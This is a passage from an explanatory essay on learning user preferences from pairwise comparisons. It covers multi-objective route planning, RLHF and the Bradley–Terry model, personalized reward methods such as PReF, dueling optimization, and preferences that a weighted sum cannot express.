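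The effect may be smaller for everyday decisions, since staying at home is not nearly as bad as dying. Robinson and colleagues also used a variant that avoids extreme comparisons. For short seizures, they replaced death in the gamble with a poor but survivable state of health, and compared that state with death only once. A navigation service could use a slow bus as the fallback in most of its lotteries, and run one separate search to compare the bus with not travelling. This would work if the user considers the bus worse than the other policies.

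### Making risk an objective

A defender of the linear model can reply that a user who fears a late arrival has another objective. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability of entering an undesirable "error state" and show how to write it as a cumulative return, which is the form the 2023 model requires.

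For the airport trip, the first objective could be the minutes saved compared with a 3-hour journey, and the second could be 1 for arriving within 90 minutes and 0 otherwise. The road's value vector is then (126, 0.9) and the subway's is (120, 1). A user prefers the subway if arriving on time is worth more than 60 saved minutes, and comparisons can reveal whether it is. The weighted trajectory set must also include late arrivals with their correct total probability. By adding more time limits, a designer could approximate any preference for earlier arrival, including a non-linear one.

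Some kinds of risk can't be expressed as a weighted average of returns. Hayes and colleagues list the variance of the reward, the worst possible outcome and the probability of an error state as three common measures of risk, but only the last is an average over trajectories. Shao and colleagues themselves say drivers care about the worst arrival time, which a weighted average can't express because the road's worst time is 3 hours whether an accident happens on one trip in ten or one in a million.

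Each added objective also requires more questions and a larger trajectory set, and the states of the MDP must record the time already spent on the road. Comparisons can't reveal a concern that the model leaves out. A new objective changes only which outcomes count, so a user who reacts to "10 per cent" as if it were 20 will still give distorted answers.

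## How does the method relate to learning from human preferences in practice?

Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between two outputs, the developer fits a reward function to their choices, and the model then learns to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, trace the technique to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They note that it often takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. It differs from the 2023 method in four main ways:

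| | Shao and colleagues | Standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | One set of weights per person | One reward function for everybody |
| Options compared | Two policies | Two outputs, such as answers to the same prompt |
| Errors | None when the gap exceeds ε | Random, but rarer when the gap is large |
| Measure of quality | k objectives that somebody has already defined | A reward function learned from the choices |

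### What noisy answers reveal

RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of noisy choice. In this model, if one output's reward is higher than the other's by g, people choose it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), the formula that *IMO3* uses for ratings of single policies. The probability is 73 per cent for a gap of 1 and 95 per cent for a gap of 3. In the 2023 model, the answer instead changes abruptly when the gap reaches ε.

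As with those ratings, the frequency of each answer shows how large the gap is, which is why RLHF can work with single outputs and without lotteries. In the earlier example of good, mediocre and bad drives, exact comparisons couldn't show whether the good drive was worth 10 or 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose it over the mediocre drive, worth 4, 99.8 per cent of the time if it was worth 10 and 88 per cent of the time if it was worth 6, so enough repeated choices would show which value was right.

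This works only if people make errors at the rate the formula predicts. Someone who always picks the better drive, whether it is slightly or much better, reveals nothing about how much better it is. The 2023 algorithm can still measure such a person's preferences, because it changes the options until the person can't tell them apart.

A shared reward function also hides how much people disagree. If 70 of 100 choices favour a formal answer over a casual one, the fitted reward for the formal answer is higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The result is the same whether all 100 people lean slightly towards formality or 70 people always want it and 30 never do.

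### Personal weights for language models

Two more recent methods infer a separate set of weights for each user of a language model. Neither paper cites Shao and colleagues, so they are parallel work rather than applications of the 2023 algorithm. (*DP-Dueling* (2024), a paper on learning from preferences while protecting users' privacy, does cite it.)

In PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, each user's reward is a weighted sum, like the personalized value in the 2023 paper. The terms are base rewards, each of which scores an answer in one respect, such as formality. A weight can be negative, since a user may dislike formality.

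A neural network learns the base rewards from a dataset in which many users judge the same pairs of answers, so nobody has to define them in advance. PReF searches for a few base rewards and a set of weights for each user that together reproduce these judgments. Many combinations fit equally well, so the base rewards have no predetermined meaning. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label them afterwards, and its labels included "Informal vs. Formal".

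For a new user, only the weights are unknown. PReF keeps track of which weights are still plausible and asks the user to compare a pair of answers for which those weights leave the user's choice most uncertain. In a test with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, although an appendix chart shows results for only 25. Each volunteer made 30 choices. PReF used the first 15 to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer compared a standard answer from GPT-4o with a version revised to suit those weights. Volunteers preferred the personalized version 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6 per cent.

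Some volunteers almost always preferred the personalized answer, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the base rewards may have covered too few traits. They learned these rewards from simulated users who differed in only seven ways, such as whether they liked long or short answers. The volunteers never saw an answer revised to suit someone else's tastes, so some of the benefit may have come from revision itself.

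PReF used eight base rewards in this study, so it had about two answers for each weight. The 2023 algorithm could need up to 45 questions for six objectives, but it is designed to find a policy close to the best one, whereas PReF only had to improve on a generic response.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) criticize methods like PReF for estimating each user's weights in isolation and treating every estimate as equally certain. Their method describes a user by a probability distribution and draws on patterns shared by many users. It predicted choices more accurately than PReF on three benchmarks.

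In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from predefined rewards, as Shao and colleagues do. They train a separate version of a language model for each reward: 29 for summarizing radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, starts from the assumption that all rewards matter equally on average. It updates the weights using the user's choices, then blends the versions in proportion to the estimated weights.

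After 100 choices from each simulated user, the personalized Bayesian blends beat an equal blend in 91.7 per cent of decided comparisons for summaries, 77.1 per cent for captions and 64.3 per cent for stories. But a simpler maximum-likelihood fit, which picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable, beat the Bayesian blends in 71.6 per cent of decided comparisons for summaries, 55.3 per cent for captions and 56.6 per cent for stories. The Bayesian part of the method mainly made the weights more stable from one sample of choices to another.

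These results also depend heavily on simulation. For each simulated user, the same language model, given the same description, both made the choices and judged the results. In the only test with a human, an author played two roles.

Finding the right weights is enough in the 2023 setting, but with a language model, a blend made with the right weights may still strike the wrong balance between the rewards. Shen and colleagues have to assume that this doesn't happen to show that their blend is optimal.

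### When the user chooses something else

Real users don't always pick one of the options offered. Someone who dislikes both songs that a music service recommends can search for a better one. Blum and Saha, who also cowrote the 2023 paper, studied this situation with four other researchers in *Dueling Optimization with a Monotone Adversary* (Blum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023). They represent each song as a point in d-dimensional space. In each round, the program proposes two points, and the user answers with any point at least as good as both. The work is also a chapter of Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which Blum co-advised.

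The "adversary" in the title is the user, whose answers may be as uninformative as this rule allows. "Monotone" means that the answer is never worse than the proposals. Blum and colleagues count the rounds. They also add up how far the worse proposal in each round falls short of the ideal song, because the user has to listen to the songs while the program learns.

Learning can be harder when the user may answer with any better option instead of choosing between the two proposed. Suppose songs differ in tempo and loudness, and the user prefers songs closer to a hidden ideal. A natural method is to find the ideal tempo by binary search and then do the same for loudness. The program proposes two songs that differ only in tempo, (0, 0) and (1, 0), where the first number is tempo and the second is loudness. If the user must choose one of them, a user whose ideal is (0.6, 0.5) picks the second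 song, and a user whose ideal is (0.4, 0.5) picks the first. But if the user may name any better song, both could answer (0, 0.5). That answer gives the program a better song but doesn't show which half of the tempo range to search.

The 2023 algorithm would have the same difficulty. If a user had to compare A with a 0.75 chance of B and asked for C instead, the algorithm would have no basis for raising or lowering the probability.

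Blum and colleagues solve the problem with random guesses. Their program proposes the best point found so far and another a short, random step away, and whatever the user returns becomes the new starting point. An unlucky guess doesn't undo earlier progress, because the user never returns anything worse than the current point.

Their result for linear preferences assumes that every song is a point on a sphere of radius 1 and that its value is ⟨x, x*⟩, where x* is the user's ideal song. Let z be the amount by which the current song falls short of the ideal. The method works as follows:

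1. The program takes a random step with a length proportional to √(z/d). With a probability of at least 1/8, the step points far enough towards the ideal to reduce z by a fraction of order 1/d.
2. About d successful steps therefore reduce z by a constant factor, such as one half.
3. The program can't observe z, so it works in phases and assumes a smaller z in each one. Phase i lasts about i·d rounds. The extra factor of i keeps the total probability of failure small, even over infinitely many phases.
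4. Bringing z below ε takes about log(1/ε) phases. The total number of rounds is proportional to d(1 + 2 + … + log(1/ε)), which is O(d log²(1/ε)).
5. The cost of phase i is at most proportional to i·d/2ⁱ. The sum 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … equals 2, so the total cost is O(d), however long the user keeps listening.

The proof in the November 2023 version uses shorter steps, proportional to z rather than √z. With those steps, the number of rounds would grow at least as fast as 1/√ε, but the longer steps described here give the bound that Blum and colleagues state.

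They also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of d rounds, written Ω(d), and must incur a cost of that order. This bound holds even if the user always picks one of the two proposals, so allowing other answers doesn't make the problem fundamentally harder as d grows. Offering m songs at a time reduces the bound only to d/log m, because T choices among m options can distinguish at most mᵀ tastes, while the number of clearly different tastes grows exponentially with d. Going from two songs to 16 would therefore save at most about three-quarters of the rounds.

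A real music service also has a finite catalogue, so the program can't propose every point on the sphere. Blum and colleagues cite a related result by Gollapudi and others, which implies that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with d when the available songs are a finite set of well-separated points.

Mistakes are also harder to correct when the user can name any song. With only two possible answers and a fixed error rate, the program can repeat each question and take the majority answer. If the user is right with probability 1/2 + ν, this takes about 1/ν² repetitions, or roughly six for an error rate of 10 per cent and 100 for 40 per cent. A user who can name any song may give a different answer each time, so there may be no majority. Blum and colleagues leave this problem open.

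Majority voting could also protect the binary search in the 2023 algorithm, where a single wrong answer can lead to a wrong result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, though, it would require many repeated questions, because the search moves towards options of equal value, where errors are most common. At a reward gap of 0.1, the user picks the better option only 52.5 per cent of the time, so a reliable answer takes about 1,600 repetitions. PReF and Bayesian Pairwise Merging avoid this repetition by fitting the weights to all the answers at once.

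### Preferences that don't fit a weighted sum

Some consistent rules for choosing can't be expressed as weights at all. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give the example of someone who prefers whichever option is better on two out of three features. Suppose three routes have these scores:

| Route | Speed | Comfort | Scenery |
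|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

This person prefers route X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No method that gives each route a single score, such as a weighted sum, can produce this cycle.

A group can have the same cycle even if every member's preferences are linear. If one person cares only about speed, another only about comfort and a third only about scenery, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. A shared reward function can't represent these majorities. Using separate weights for each person avoids the problem.

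Colaço Carr and colleagues replace the reward function with a number for every pair of state–action combinations, which measures how strongly the user prefers one to the other. They look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Choosing each of the three routes with equal probability has this property. Under a standard technical condition, such a policy always exists, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time, as in an ordinary MDP. Efficient planning therefore doesn't require linear preferences, but they make it easier to learn what the user wants. A map with 20 junctions and two turns at each has 40 state–action combinations, so there are 780 numbers to learn, one for each pair, while a linear user with six objectives has six weights.

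Another objection is that some options may be incomparable. Drago and colleagues allow "incomparable" as an extra answer. They point out that developers often discard such cases, as Christiano and colleagues did, although the cases show where a person's goals conflict. They extend the Bradley–Terry model so that "incomparable" becomes more likely as the difference between the options varies more from one objective to another. With one reasonable choice of settings, an option that is better by 3 on both of two objectives is chosen 88 per cent of the time. If it is better by 3 on one and worse by 3 on the other, the answer is "incomparable" 95 per cent of the time.

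This kind of answer could lead the 2023 algorithm to make the wrong recommendation. In the earlier example with A at (8, 2) and B at (3, 6), the second question of the binary search compares B with a 0.5 chance of A, which is worth (4, 1). Each option is better on one objective, so a user might feel unable to choose. If the algorithm treated this answer as "indistinguishable", it would calculate that A is worth twice as much as B and recommend A, even though the user has already said that B is better.

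Allowing for incomparability also has drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, fitting any model that meets their basic requirements is a non-convex problem, so standard methods may settle on a poor fit. Their approach also produces a Pareto front, from which someone still has to choose a policy.

Supporters of linear models can defend them partly on practical grounds. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2026) notes that programs for solving combinatorial problems often can't handle non-linear objectives, and that linear models are widely used and supported by psychological research on decision making. The quantities in a weighted sum can also be non-linear, which makes the model more flexible. In PReF, for example, each base reward comes from a neural network and can depend on the text in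 complicated ways.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with PAL, a method that gives each user an ideal point and scores answers by their distance from it. After 20 choices from each simulated user, PReF's answers beat those of the original model 85 per cent of the time, and PAL's 61 per cent. However, the test suited a linear model, because each simulated user liked two traits, such as brevity and humour, and none wanted only a moderate amount of either.
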